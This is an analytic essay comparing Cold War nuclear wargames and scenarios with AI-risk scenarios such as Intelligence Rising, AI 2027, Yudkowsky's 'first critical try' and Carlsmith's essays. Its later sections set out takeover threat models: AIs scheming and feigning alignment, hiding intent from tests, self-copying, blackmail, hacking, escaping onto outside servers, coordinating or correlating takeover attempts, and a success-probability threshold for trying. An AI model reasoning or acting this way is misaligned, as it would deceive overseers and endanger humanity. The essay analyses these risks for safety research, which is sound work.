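Game theory seemed to offer a way to study threats. Suppose that two governments are in a crisis and each can either stand firm or give way. If only one gives way, it loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both stand firm there is a war, and each loses *D*, a number much larger than 1. In the table, A's result comes first:

| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
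| A stands firm | 1, −1 | −*D*, −*D* |

This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by departing alone. Chicken has two equilibria in which one government always stands firm and the other always gives way. In a third, each stands firm with some probability *p*. Neither government then has a reason to prefer one choice over the other, so standing firm and giving way must be worth the same on average:

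(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × *D* = −*p*

This gives *p* = 1/*D*, and the chance that both stand firm is 1/*D*². If war is ten times as bad as giving way, the governments go to war in one crisis out of a hundred, and if it is a hundred times as bad, in one out of ten thousand. In the other two equilibria they never go to war.

These results follow from the assumptions, but the mathematics cannot determine the value of *D* or which equilibrium two real governments would reach. The calculation also assumes that both governments are calm and know what the other wants. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, criticizes the Cold War literature on escalation for relying so heavily on rational choice, which might be rare once somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

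RAND's analysts relied on game theory less than their reputation suggests. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery 2021), a history of RAND's early political games, quotes Wohlstetter's 1991 complaint that writers had romanticized RAND scientists' supposed use of game theory to reach authoritative decisions. He called this "a vast exaggeration". The basing study, for example, depended more on cost estimates and maps than on game-theoretic equilibria.

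### RAND's two Cold War Games

In the mid-1950s two divisions at RAND each built a game about international politics, and both called it the Cold War Game. The mathematicians, including Olaf Helmer and Alexander Mood, built the first and hoped to develop it until it could test real strategies. Helmer described war-gaming as "a substitute for experimentation", since nobody could drop bombs on armies and factories to see what would happen. He wanted experts to use their judgment when setting up the model, not while playing. A player was to act as "something like an analogue computer", taking in information about the situation and producing decisions.

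The social scientists thought this design ridiculous. Four of them, Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer, Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt, created a rival game and played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Emery describes how the two versions differed:

| | Mathematicians' game | Social scientists' game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Each ran a centre of power; together they managed 19 countries | Teams of specialists played the American, Soviet and West European governments |
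| Moves | Trade, alliances, subversion and war, under fixed rules | Anything the referees accepted as feasible |
| Information | Everyone could see the other players' boards | Moves went secretly to referees, who could leak them or spread false reports |
| Effects of a nuclear attack | Fixed percentages | No fixed effects; referees judged how other countries would react |
| Length | Two weeks | A few days at first, a month in the last round |
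| Outcome | Nuclear war several times | No nuclear war |

The mathematicians wrote the effects of a hydrogen bomb attack into a table. An attacker that had not been hit that year destroyed 50 per cent of the target country's capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its forces, provided the target had not been hit the year before. In one early game the United States and the Soviet Union used some of their first moves to attack each other with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, in charge of an invented Middle East, then occupied both. The final round went nuclear more slowly, covering about two years of imaginary time before it ended in atomic war.

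The social scientists added a team called "Nature", which introduced events that no government controlled, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of important people. In the last round three senior officials from the State Department joined RAND's specialists, and nearly everyone worked on the game full time for a month. The players quarrelled convincingly, and the French team kept changing its government and its commitments, to the despair of the Americans. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, reported that the players felt a "crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the officials they had criticized.

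Emery attributes the difference in outcomes to realism. The social scientists' players felt the weight of their decisions, which engaged their moral intuitions even though nobody discussed ethics openly, while the mathematicians' players were moving quantities around a board. But he admits that it is not certain why the mathematicians' players were so ready to use nuclear weapons, since they may not have taken the game seriously or may have been deliberately testing its limits.

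The comparison can't settle the matter, because almost everything differed between the two games, including the players, the rules, the secrecy and the time available. The social scientists' game also made restraint more likely by requiring the Soviet and European teams to do what they thought their governments would really do. If the specialists already believed those governments were cautious, they would have played them cautiously, and the peaceful result would partly reflect that assumption.

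Later games give Emery's account mixed support. Davison and others took the social scientists' design to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 games in that tradition, played between 1958 and 1972 by diplomats, officers and civilian strategists. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of them. Of 77 participants who answered a question about their emotional involvement, about 65 per cent called it extreme or intense. This fits Emery's view that immersive games produce restraint. But the players' stated reasons for restraint were mostly fear of retaliation, the impracticality of nuclear weapons and damage to their country's reputation, and they seldom made moral arguments. Emery answers that strategists kept moral arguments private because they did not consider them respectable. This is plausible, but the records of the games can't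 confirm it because they don't show what players kept private.

Neither of RAND's games measured how likely nuclear war was. Players in the mathematicians' game treated a hydrogen bomb attack as a move with known losses, while players in the social scientists' game treated it as a disaster, with referees and colleagues reminding them of its consequences throughout a month of discussion. A planner could learn which group behaved more like a government in a crisis only by comparing both with real crises.

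### The Berlin games

Schelling ran a series of war games about Berlin during the 1961 crisis, when the Soviet Union was pressing the Western powers to leave the city. *Politically unthinkable?* (Michaels, 2024) quotes later interviews with Schelling and with Carl Kaysen, an economist then on the White House staff who took part in the games.

Schelling's team needed a situation that could plausibly lead to nuclear war. They tried an uprising in East Germany, Polish sabotage of Soviet troops on their way to reinforce East Germany, and an invasion of Yugoslavia similar to the 1956 invasion of Hungary. He recalled that it was extremely difficult to tell a believable story in which the two alliances moved step by step to the edge of nuclear war without both sides doing foolish things.

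The players made it harder still. In one game, an uprising began in East Berlin and West German police rushed to help the rebels. Schelling, the controller, fed in new information to keep the crisis going, but Kaysen said that whatever he did, "we damped it down". Schelling considered this the most impressive thing about the games. William Kaufmann, another strategist, took part in high-level discussions with the allies and said they would have nothing to do with the nuclear options. When they joined Schelling's games, nobody on the allied side was ever willing to do anything.

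The games were better evidence about deliberate escalation than about accidents. Players who have time to think and share an interest in avoiding war will look for a way out, and real leaders probably would too. But real leaders may also face an unauthorized launch or a false warning, which can happen even if nobody wants to escalate. RAND's two Cold War Games had also left out accidents and mistaken launches, according to Emery. In October 1962, a year after the Berlin games, Kennedy faced a real crisis over Cuba. His aide Theodore Sorensen reported that Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

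### Michaels's objection to nuclear scenarios

Michaels asks why nuclear weapons go off so often in scenarios and never in actual conflicts. He answers that scenario writers usually want to know what to do once a government has decided to use nuclear weapons, so they take the decision for granted. They explain which missiles would hit which targets but hardly ever why anybody would fire them.

His main example is the Soviet first strike, which American officials and analysts used for decades to justify new weapons, including the MX missile. In a typical version, the Soviet Union destroys American missiles in their silos, bombers on the ground and submarines in port. It then threatens to destroy American cities unless the United States agrees to a ceasefire. Critics attacked the scenario on technical grounds, pointing out that less than a fifth of the American warheads that could reach the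 Soviet Union were on land-based missiles, so thousands of warheads would survive for use in retaliation. Supporters replied that the Soviet Union could protect its people by evacuating its cities. But an American government study in 1977 estimated that evacuating most of the urban population would take three days, which would give the surprise attack away.

Bunn and Tsipis's calculation, in which bad luck left more than half of the American silos intact, was a technical criticism of this kind. Michaels thinks such criticisms are strong but incomplete, because supporters can answer each one with another technical argument. Supporters had a much weaker case on why the Soviet Union would attack. The physicist Edward Teller suggested in 1975 that the Soviet Union might demand an end to American influence outside the western hemisphere, or even outside the English-speaking part of North America.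 A Harvard study group in 1983 imagined that Soviet leaders would attack out of frustration over the status of Berlin. Neither explained how destroying missile silos and killing millions of Americans would achieve these aims.

Michaels proposes that the author of a nuclear scenario should have to explain four things:

1. what political aim the government has, and why nuclear weapons would serve it better than other means;
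2. what extreme circumstances have overturned the long record of not using them;
3. who gives the order, and at what moment;
4. how those leaders expect world politics to change once they have used them.

Michaels also rejects the premise behind Kahn's argument. Strategists who ask about nuclear war find no relevant experience, so they can claim to know as much about it as any general, as Enthoven once told one. They find a great deal of experience if they ask instead about wars and crises in which nuclear weapons might have played a part. Michaels lists 13, from the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 to the war in Ukraine. The United States lost in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union lost its allies and then broke up without using them. He infers that leaders find nuclear weapons both frightening and unsuitable for almost everything they want to achieve.

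Kahn's answer to this kind of objection was that implausible wars do happen. He once asked colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and they found the result too implausible. In an earlier book he recalled that in December 1938 Lloyd's of London offered odds of 32 to 1 against a war in 1939, and that ten of twelve European reporters polled in August 1939 expected no war that year.

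Michaels replies that analysts have to base their assumptions on how governments have behaved, and that anyone who predicts a departure from that record has to explain it. This is not decisive, because the record includes the outbreak of war in 1914 and 1939. His better reply is that an author who makes the Soviet leaders irrational enough to start a nuclear war must also explain why a new American missile would deter them. This is a serious problem for the first-strike scenario, because people used it to argue for new missiles.

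Michaels's 13 cases without nuclear use also cannot show, by their number alone, that the chance of nuclear use was tiny. If the chance were the same in every case and the cases were independent, the calculation from the missile tests would give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 21 per cent per case. This is only a rough guide, because the cases were not identical or independent, and some are really groups of crises. Michaels's argument depends more on what leaders said and did in those crises, which is much richer evidence than the count.

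### The outbreak of a war and its conduct

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the cases on Michaels's list, so they are evidence about how leaders approach the decision to use one, but they can't show what leaders would do after the first explosion.

Kahn also thought that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken the barrier against further use in later disputes. He believed that governments with reliable control over their forces would probably become extremely cautious after a nuclear exchange rather than respond blindly. Both claims are plausible. The second matters a great deal to any plan for a limited nuclear war, but the crises since 1945 provide almost no evidence for or against it, because leaders trying to avoid a first use are in a very different position from leaders whose cities have just been attacked. The scholar Carol Cohn, who spent time among defense analysts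 in the 1980s, observed that they imagined limited nuclear war as an exchange between calm leaders who knew exactly which weapons the other side had used and on which targets.

Experience of other wars can fill a small part of this gap. Wilson uses Japan in 1945 to ask whether destroying cities makes a government surrender. American bombers attacked 68 Japanese cities that summer and destroyed, on average, half of each. Hiroshima ranked seventeenth by the share of the city destroyed. On 8 August the members of Japan's Supreme Council did not think the bombing of Hiroshima was worth meeting about. The next morning, within about six hours of learning that the Soviet Union had attacked, they met to discuss surrender. Wilson concludes that the Soviet attack caused the surrender and the atomic bomb had little to do with it. Historians still disagree, and some give the bomb much more weight. In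 either case the evidence is limited, because Japan could not retaliate in kind.

Michaels is therefore largely right about how a nuclear war might start, and Kahn about how one would be fought. Strategists had dozens of real decisions to study when they asked how a war might start, though many made too little use of them. To work out how it would be fought, they had to depend on models, and changing a table of losses or an instruction to the players could change the results.

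### Intelligence Rising

Researchers who study advanced AI have adopted some of the same methods. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. They place their work in the tradition of military wargaming and of the scenarios that Kahn pioneered at RAND. The game's designers intend it to teach people about the risks of advanced AI and to explore how the future might go, not to forecast it.

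Players form four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides how to divide its AI research. Teams can keep both choices secret. All teams commit to their choices before the facilitator, who runs the game, announces what happens. Research moves along two tracks, one for language and knowledge of the world and one for learning to act in complex environments. The tracks end in "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the industrial revolution did.

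Teams stole each other's AI models and research secrets in nearly every game. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often neglected it in private. The teams tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the side losing the race often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate. After running these games, the facilitators became more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

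The evidence for these patterns is fairly weak, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The three facilitators whose impressions they report had helped design the game and were among the paper's four authors. They had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. Many of the players worked in AI or were training to do so, which the facilitators thought made the games more realistic. But these players also brought ideas about AI races to the game, much as RAND's specialists brought ideas about Soviet caution.

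When a team builds a very advanced AI system, the facilitator has to rule on how safe it is. Like the table of hydrogen bomb losses in the mathematicians' game, this ruling stands in for something nobody knows. Such a game can help people explore what governments and companies might do if they believed a system was safe or dangerous, but it can't provide evidence about whether the system would be safe.

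RAND's social scientists had another advantage, because their Soviet team included people who had studied the Soviet government for years, and Soviet leaders were human beings with recognizable fears and interests. No player could draw on comparable knowledge to play an AI that is more capable than any person and whose goals are unknown. In Intelligence Rising, none of the four teams plays the AI.

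### *AI 2027* and its grades

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, is a detailed scenario in Kahn's sense. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses AI systems to speed up its own AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues, and misaligned AI systems take over and kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems that its staff can monitor more easily, and people remain in control.

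Much of the story before that division consists of dated predictions, including ones about the abilities of AI systems and the money and computing power behind them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that had come due, and they updated the grading in July. Readers could therefore compare part of the scenario with what had happened, though most of the story was still in the future.

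Before a nuclear war began, nobody could check a scenario's account of how it would unfold. Analysts could check some of the inputs, such as how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and they sometimes found large mistakes. But if a scenario said that half the silos would survive and the attacker would then offer a ceasefire, no earlier event could show whether it was on the right track. AI development is gradual enough that readers can check the predictions in *AI 2027* about the period leading up to the danger year by year, and see where they are wrong.

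The grades cannot reach the takeover itself. The two endings follow the same opening, so events that match or contradict the opening do not favour one ending over the other. In terms of probability,

new odds of takeover = old odds × P(evidence | takeover) / P(evidence | control)

where the old and new odds compare the takeover ending with the one in which people keep control. If both endings predict the same events up to the point where they divide, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Early events could still matter indirectly. Faster progress than expected, for example, might leave less time for safety research and make a takeover more likely. But that conclusion depends on a further theory about how hard alignment is, which the grades do not test.

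The takeover ending also requires assumptions about what a very capable system would want, whether it would hide this from people testing it, perhaps because it recognized the tests, and whether it would act when it had a real chance of success. Michaels asks anyone who writes a nuclear scenario to identify who decides, what they want and why they now do something that nobody has done before. He could name 13 occasions when leaders who had nuclear weapons did not use them. In the takeover ending the AI systems make the decision, and there is no comparable record of AI systems that could have taken over from humanity but did not.

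## What the "first critical try" claim says

In "AGI Ruin" (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from this missing record that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running a dangerously intelligent system. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

### From "AGI Ruin" to Before and After

Yudkowsky defined "dangerous" by what a system could do, regardless of the job its developers had given it. An AI that could design working molecular-scale machines would qualify if its developers had asked for such machines, or if it could get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to mix the ingredients for them. An AI would also qualify if it could hack enough computers to build a smarter successor, or if it could manipulate people at will and had any way to exchange messages with them.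 Developers could therefore reach the critical try while they thought the system was doing routine work.

Yudkowsky did not claim that alignment is impossible. He thought that if people could go back four years after every disaster and try again, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this kind of learning to that of the pioneers of flight, who jumped off hilltops and sometimes died before anyone designed a plane they could control. Yudkowsky also wrote that he would settle for a powerful system with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

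In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares restated the claim as the passage from Before, when an AI system does not correctly see itself as having a realistic option of killing everyone, to After, when it does. This version puts more emphasis on what the system knows. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that the danger may come from a set of superintelligences (AI systems that surpass people at almost every mental task) as well as from a single one. Developers may also run out of time before any system can kill everyone, because a system might first become able to resist their attempts to align it.

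An AI could be able to take over without realising it. Its good behaviour would then be no better evidence of alignment than good behaviour in a laboratory, even though the danger would already be real.

Neither text sets the argument out step by step, but it has five premises:

1. At some point, AI could disempower humanity if it tried.
2. From then on, people are safe only if the AI does not choose to try.
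3. Nobody could correct a failure at that point.
4. Nobody can test alignment under those conditions beforehand.
5. What developers learn earlier may not carry over well enough.

The middle three premises follow almost entirely from the first. If an AI could take over, then only its own choice would stop it, a failure would be irreversible by definition, and a full test would be the critical try itself. The other two premises, that AI will become able to overpower humanity and that earlier lessons may not carry over, depend on facts about AI.

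Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could win even if it were only as clever as a moderately brilliant person. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), such an AI could copy itself almost instantly, while a human takes about 20 years to reach adulthood. It could think faster and work without breaks. It might start by paying or blackmailing people over the internet, then hack the systems that control infrastructure, and later operate machinery of its own.

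Kraus (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that intelligence is not the same as power. Better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would make a takeover harder, and billions of people, perhaps with billions of capable AI agents, might want to stop any single system from taking over. This is a good objection to the idea that a slightly superhuman AI would win easily, but it is weaker if the AI is much more capable than that. Other AI agents would also help only if people could trust them.

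### Irreversible mistakes and likely ones

Parts of this argument apply to almost anything people do. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) separates those parts from the ones that make AI a special case. Carlsmith is a philosopher who then worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and later announced a move to the AI company Anthropic.

Someone who sips from a newly bought bottle of water assumes that it contains no deadly poison. If the assumption is false, the drinker dies and can't learn from the mistake. The sip is therefore a first critical try, but nobody worries about it because poisoned bottles are so rare. In Carlsmith's next example, scientists carry out a new, small experiment near a supervolcano. If it set off an eruption that wiped out humanity, nobody could try again. But the experiment can still be reasonable if the evidence shows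 that such an eruption is extremely unlikely.

A failure's irreversibility proves little unless the failure is also reasonably likely. With 8.3 billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone amounts to about eight deaths on average. A one-in-ten chance of the same irreversible disaster amounts to 830 million, even without counting future generations.

The phrase "getting it right" can also mislead, because it suggests that survival depends on skill. In Carlsmith's variation on the volcano example, the evidence is less clear and the scientists think there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Perhaps no experiment of this size could in fact set off the volcano, however badly they carried it out. But the scientists don't know that, so they would still be wrong to go ahead.

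Something similar could be true of AI. Developers may fear that a system is "scheming", or pretending to be aligned to gain power later. Ordinary training may never produce scheming, in which case the system would be safe even though nobody had worked out how to prevent it. The physicists who worried in 1942 about igniting the atmosphere were in this position. They had to find out whether nitrogen would burn, but they did not have to design the bomb in a particular way to avoid the disaster. Carlsmith mentions a hypothetical version of the 1945 test in which the physicist Hans Bethe was less sure of his calculations.

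People also succeed at difficult things they could not fully test, such as the first moon landing. Carlsmith attributes such successes to earlier work in settings where failure mattered less but which were similar enough to teach engineers what they needed. In the later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he says he is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had the chance. Nobody can fully test this, but knowing Bob well is enough to justify the confidence.

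Most of the argument therefore depends on whether developers can learn enough from safer cases. Someone who thinks developers can may accept the rest of it and still expect the first critical try to go well.

### Learning from safe cases

Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test an AI in situations where it can't do catastrophic harm, but they need it to behave well in situations where it can. He lists five things that make this harder than trusting Bob.

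Developers may not be able to tell good behaviour from bad even in a safe setting, for instance when an AI takes thousands of complicated actions in a field they don't understand. They might then reward it for lies they didn't notice. Sometimes they can recognise bad behaviour but can't train it away. In 2025 Carlsmith gave the example of "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Some situations can't be tested because they don't exist yet. For example, nobody can show an AI a world in which someone has really cured cancer. The AI may also deliberately mislead the people studying it, who understand little of how it reaches its decisions.

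As AI improves, developers have fewer safe ways to test the systems they most need to understand. If a system were extremely good at manipulation, any long conversation with a person might be dangerous, and if it were extremely good at hacking, running it on an ordinary computer might be dangerous too.

The problem is easier because an AI has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith thinks it plausible that more powerful models will behave at least as well outside their training conditions as existing ones do. But he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at relying on the motives of AI systems that are smarter than people and have strange drives.

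Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the risk with Newton's mechanics. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine that aliens offer Earth great wealth for making a delivery to another star, and will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have an enormous number of successful predictions to support them. The only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. But Newton's laws fail close to the speed of light, so the delivery would fail.

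The error grows with speed. For a spacecraft travelling at 17 kilometres a second, Newton's formula underestimates the kinetic energy by about two parts in a billion. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the actual kinetic energy is more than three times what the formula gives.

This is a good example of a theory that can pass every available test and still fail in new conditions. But the error grows smoothly. It is already about 0.8 per cent at a tenth of the speed of light, so engineers who could fly faster and faster probes would see the theory going wrong long before it became useless. The aliens' bargain is frightening because it allows no flights at intermediate speeds. Kraus thinks AI development might allow the equivalent of those flights, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important change will come only when a system can really take over.

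### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

The first premise refers simply to "AI", but a takeover by one system would differ from a takeover by many. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, according to how many AI agents would have to act and whether they would have to cooperate.

He counts several running copies of an AI as a single agent if they share an origin and work towards the same results in the world, so a million copies of one model could be one agent. AIs from different companies would be separate agents even if their goals happened to be similar. Copies of one model would also be separate agents if each cared only about itself.

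An AI agent has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. For example, it might improve and copy itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent this by spreading power widely and continually improving defences, so that the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist any one agent. He considers this worth working towards, and if it succeeded, there would be no first critical try of this kind.

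A set of agents has a coordination advantage if they are able to work together and could take over by doing so. Attempts to prevent a unilateral takeover could create this danger. A company might need one superintelligent AI to defend its computers against another, and a country might need an army run by AI to protect it from a rival's. Each AI would keep the others in check, but together they might have more power than all the people they were protecting.

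Carlsmith thinks a coordination advantage will probably appear if AI development continues without slowing. People could delay it by relying more on simple tools they can verify and on AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own. They could also try to stop AI agents from communicating secretly, though he expects this to be hard with highly superintelligent agents. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a plan for superintelligences to police one another would have to work the first time.

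AI agents could also take over without any agreement among themselves. A set of agents has a short-term correlation advantage if people would lose control when all of them sought power within a short period. A war or natural disaster might give many of them an opportunity at once. Or one agent might openly start seizing power and others join in, hoping for a share if it succeeded or fearing they would be worse off if people stopped it. One commenter on the essay suggests that almost any conspicuous event might work as a signal.

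Carlsmith thinks this is even harder to avoid than a coordination advantage, because cutting off communication between the agents would not be enough to prevent it. Missiles can similarly fail together because they share a fault (a common-mode failure), but AI agents with different designs and goals might act together without sharing any fault, because they all see the same opportunity.

With a long-term correlation advantage, the attempts could happen over a longer period. In Carlsmith's example, one AI escapes from a company, copies itself onto servers in one country and starts gathering power. Some time later another does the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first. If this happens often enough and people can't contain it, they eventually lose control, even if the AIs are fighting each other. Carlsmith thinks this is easier to avoid than the short-term version, because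 people have more time to deal with each incident before the next.

A simple model with invented figures shows how much the speed of recovery matters. Suppose such incidents happen at random, four times a year on average, and people lose control if three are unresolved at once. If each takes a month to resolve, the average number unresolved at any time is 4 × 1/12, or a third. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, gives about a 0.5 per cent chance of three or more being unresolved at a given moment. If each takes six months, the average is two and the chance rises to 32 per cent. A war that set off several incidents together would raise both chances.

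Another reader thought all four definitions too narrow. People could lose meaningful control without any AI or group of AIs being able to seize it, for example if competition rewarded organisations that removed people from their decisions. On this view, AIs might gain that ability only later, so the important mistake would come before the first critical try as Carlsmith defines it, when people could still correct it in principle but might not.

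### A try without a clear date

Carlsmith points out that an attempted takeover's chance of success might rise gradually from one AI system to the next. No particular system would then be the first to have a decisive strategic advantage, although the word "try" suggests a single occasion, such as switching on a machine.

Kraus criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for not making clear why they expect a sharp break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to mark a point of no return. Without such a break, developers could keep using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

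However, an AI's behaviour may not change gradually even if its power grows gradually. In his reply to the book, Carlsmith analyses an AI's decision about whether to attempt a takeover using four factors: how satisfied it would be without breaking the rules, how much it objects to the methods a takeover would require, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that takeover would be so easy that even a slight desire for power would be enough to motivate an attempt. If takeover would be difficult, the AI's wish to avoid failure could stop it from trying.

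Suppose that, compared with behaving well, an AI would gain *G* from a successful takeover and lose *L* from a failed one, and that it has no other objections. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worthwhile on average only when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If an AI would lose three times as much from a failed takeover as it would gain from a successful one, it would try to take over only when its chance of success was above 75 per cent. It would behave well at 20, 40 or 70 per cent and try to take over at 80 per cent. Its record of good behaviour would get longer as its power grew, but the record would not reveal that threshold.

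Developers would probably do better studying many systems. If the thresholds varied, some AIs would attempt a takeover too early and fail, and people could learn from those attempts. Carlsmith counts catching an AI in such an attempt among the failures that people can survive and study. The danger is greatest if the systems are so similar that they have nearly the same threshold, or if they can estimate their chances so well that none tries too early.

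Developers may also not know when the critical period has begun. They might keep using a system because they are confident it couldn't take over even if it tried. If they are wrong about its abilities, people's safety already depends on its motives, which nobody has checked with that in mind. Carlsmith therefore describes another kind of critical try, in which developers rely on a claim about what an AI can't do.

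The risk continues after one successful try, because developers may go on to build more powerful systems or give existing ones more dangerous options. If each of 20 such steps independently had a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. But the steps would not be independent. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith expects an early success to provide evidence that the developers' methods work. Developers could also use the AI they had made safe to help with later steps.

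### The premises applied to nuclear war

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with nuclear weapons, but mainly as technologies. According to Kraus, they argue in their supplement that superintelligence is the harder problem, partly because nuclear weapons don't copy themselves, improve themselves or outthink humanity. Neither they nor Carlsmith apply the five premises to nuclear war, so the following comparison is an inference.

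In the AI case, "failure" means an AI takeover. In nuclear strategy, it could mean either that deterrence fails and a war begins, or that the plan for fighting a war fails once the war has begun. Some of the premises apply differently to these two kinds of nuclear failure.

| Premise about AI | Nuclear counterpart | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI could disempower humanity if it tried | A nuclear power could destroy another country's cities if it attacked | Holds, for a country rather than humanity |
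| 2. Safety depends on what the AI chooses | Safety depends on what governments choose, and on avoiding accidents | Holds in altered form |
| 3. Nobody could correct a failure | Nobody could undo a war, but survivors could learn from it | Fails for humanity; may hold for a country |
| 4. Nobody can test alignment under those conditions beforehand | Nobody can rehearse a nuclear war, but crises test whether leaders will start one | Holds for fighting a war; fails for preventing one |
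| 5. Earlier lessons may not carry over well enough | Weapons tests and earlier wars may be poor guides | Holds in altered form, more for some parts of a war than others |

Countries gained the ability to destroy one another gradually. It depended on how many bombs a country had, how powerful they were, and whether its bombers or missiles could reach their targets. Carlsmith thinks AI's ability to take over might also develop gradually.

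From then on, each superpower's safety depended heavily on the other's choices. The inequality that describes an AI's decision also applies to a surprise attack. A government needs a chance of success high enough to justify the harm it would suffer if the attack failed. A second-strike capability lowers that chance and makes even a largely successful attack damaging to the attacker. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would face no retaliation after a successful takeover, because success would mean that nobody could take back control.

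Nuclear war also requires many people to cooperate. Carlsmith notes that no human could take over the world today without help from others, but that some groups may already have something like a coordination advantage, at least over individual countries. He asks how much our comfort with this depends on those groups' good motives and how much on other things. In the nuclear case, those other things include retaliation and the chance that someone in the chain of command would refuse an order. Even if neither government wanted a war, a false warning or an unauthorized launch could start one.

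The two cases differ most in whether people could recover. Scouras doubts that any of the known effects of a nuclear war would kill everyone. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Fuller argues that a disaster that kills much of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone, and he treats the Cold War as the standard case for thinking about such disasters. Kahn could write scenarios about life after a nuclear war because he expected some people to survive. Survivors would also know far more about nuclear war than anyone does now, although that would be little comfort to a country that had lost its cities and government.

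Nuclear planners had to choose their forces and threats before a war, so the chance that somebody would survive to learn from it did not help them. The comparison can therefore be useful even though an AI takeover would be more final.

Whether anyone could run a realistic test depends on which failure they were trying to avoid. In confrontations such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, leaders had a real chance to start a nuclear war, so their restraint is direct evidence about preventing one, but not about fighting one. An AI developer can get equivalent evidence only once a system has had a real opportunity to take over and has not taken it.

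Earlier lessons applied better to the physics of a nuclear war than to the decisions governments would make once it had begun. Those decisions are the closest parallel to alignment, which also depends on what a decision-maker will do with options it has never had.

Even in the nuclear case, strategists were trying to predict human beings, whose basic fears and loyalties would be the same after the first explosion as before it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's mind to change considerably as it becomes a superintelligence, and point out that it might build successors whose inner workings differ from its own. Developers would then need to know both how a system's behaviour changes in new conditions and how the system itself changes as it becomes more capable.

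## What can be learned from disasters that did not happen

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no AI system has taken over from humanity. How strongly these facts suggest safety depends on how often each disaster had a real chance to happen.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

Suppose that the chance of nuclear use is the same every year, *r*, and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through 81 years without it is then (1 − *r*)⁸¹. The same assumptions give the chance that some government will use a nuclear weapon in the next hundred years:

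| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use | Chance of nuclear use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Almost 100% |

If the risk of full-scale nuclear war had been 10 per cent a year since 1945, the chance of avoiding one until now would have been one in 5,000. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who estimates this risk only to the nearest power of ten, calls 10 per cent a year almost surely too high. Applying the missile-test calculation to 81 years without a nuclear war, instead of 20 flights without a failure, gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3.6 per cent a year.

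The record is much less useful for distinguishing between lower risks. It is only about twice as probable if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 1 per cent, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one. Yet nuclear use in the next century is unlikely at 0.1 per cent a year and more likely than not at 1 per cent.

Nobody believes that the risk was constant. If Kennedy's lower figure for the Cuban crisis, one in three, was right, and the risk in each of the other 80 years was half a per cent, the chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout was about 45 per cent, almost the same as for a steady annual risk of 1 per cent. The number of years without nuclear war therefore can't show whether the world is always slightly dangerous or extremely dangerous once in a lifetime. The years were also not independent. Washington and Moscow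 set up their hotline after the Cuban crisis, so one bad year may have made later ones safer, while a long peace may have made officials careless.

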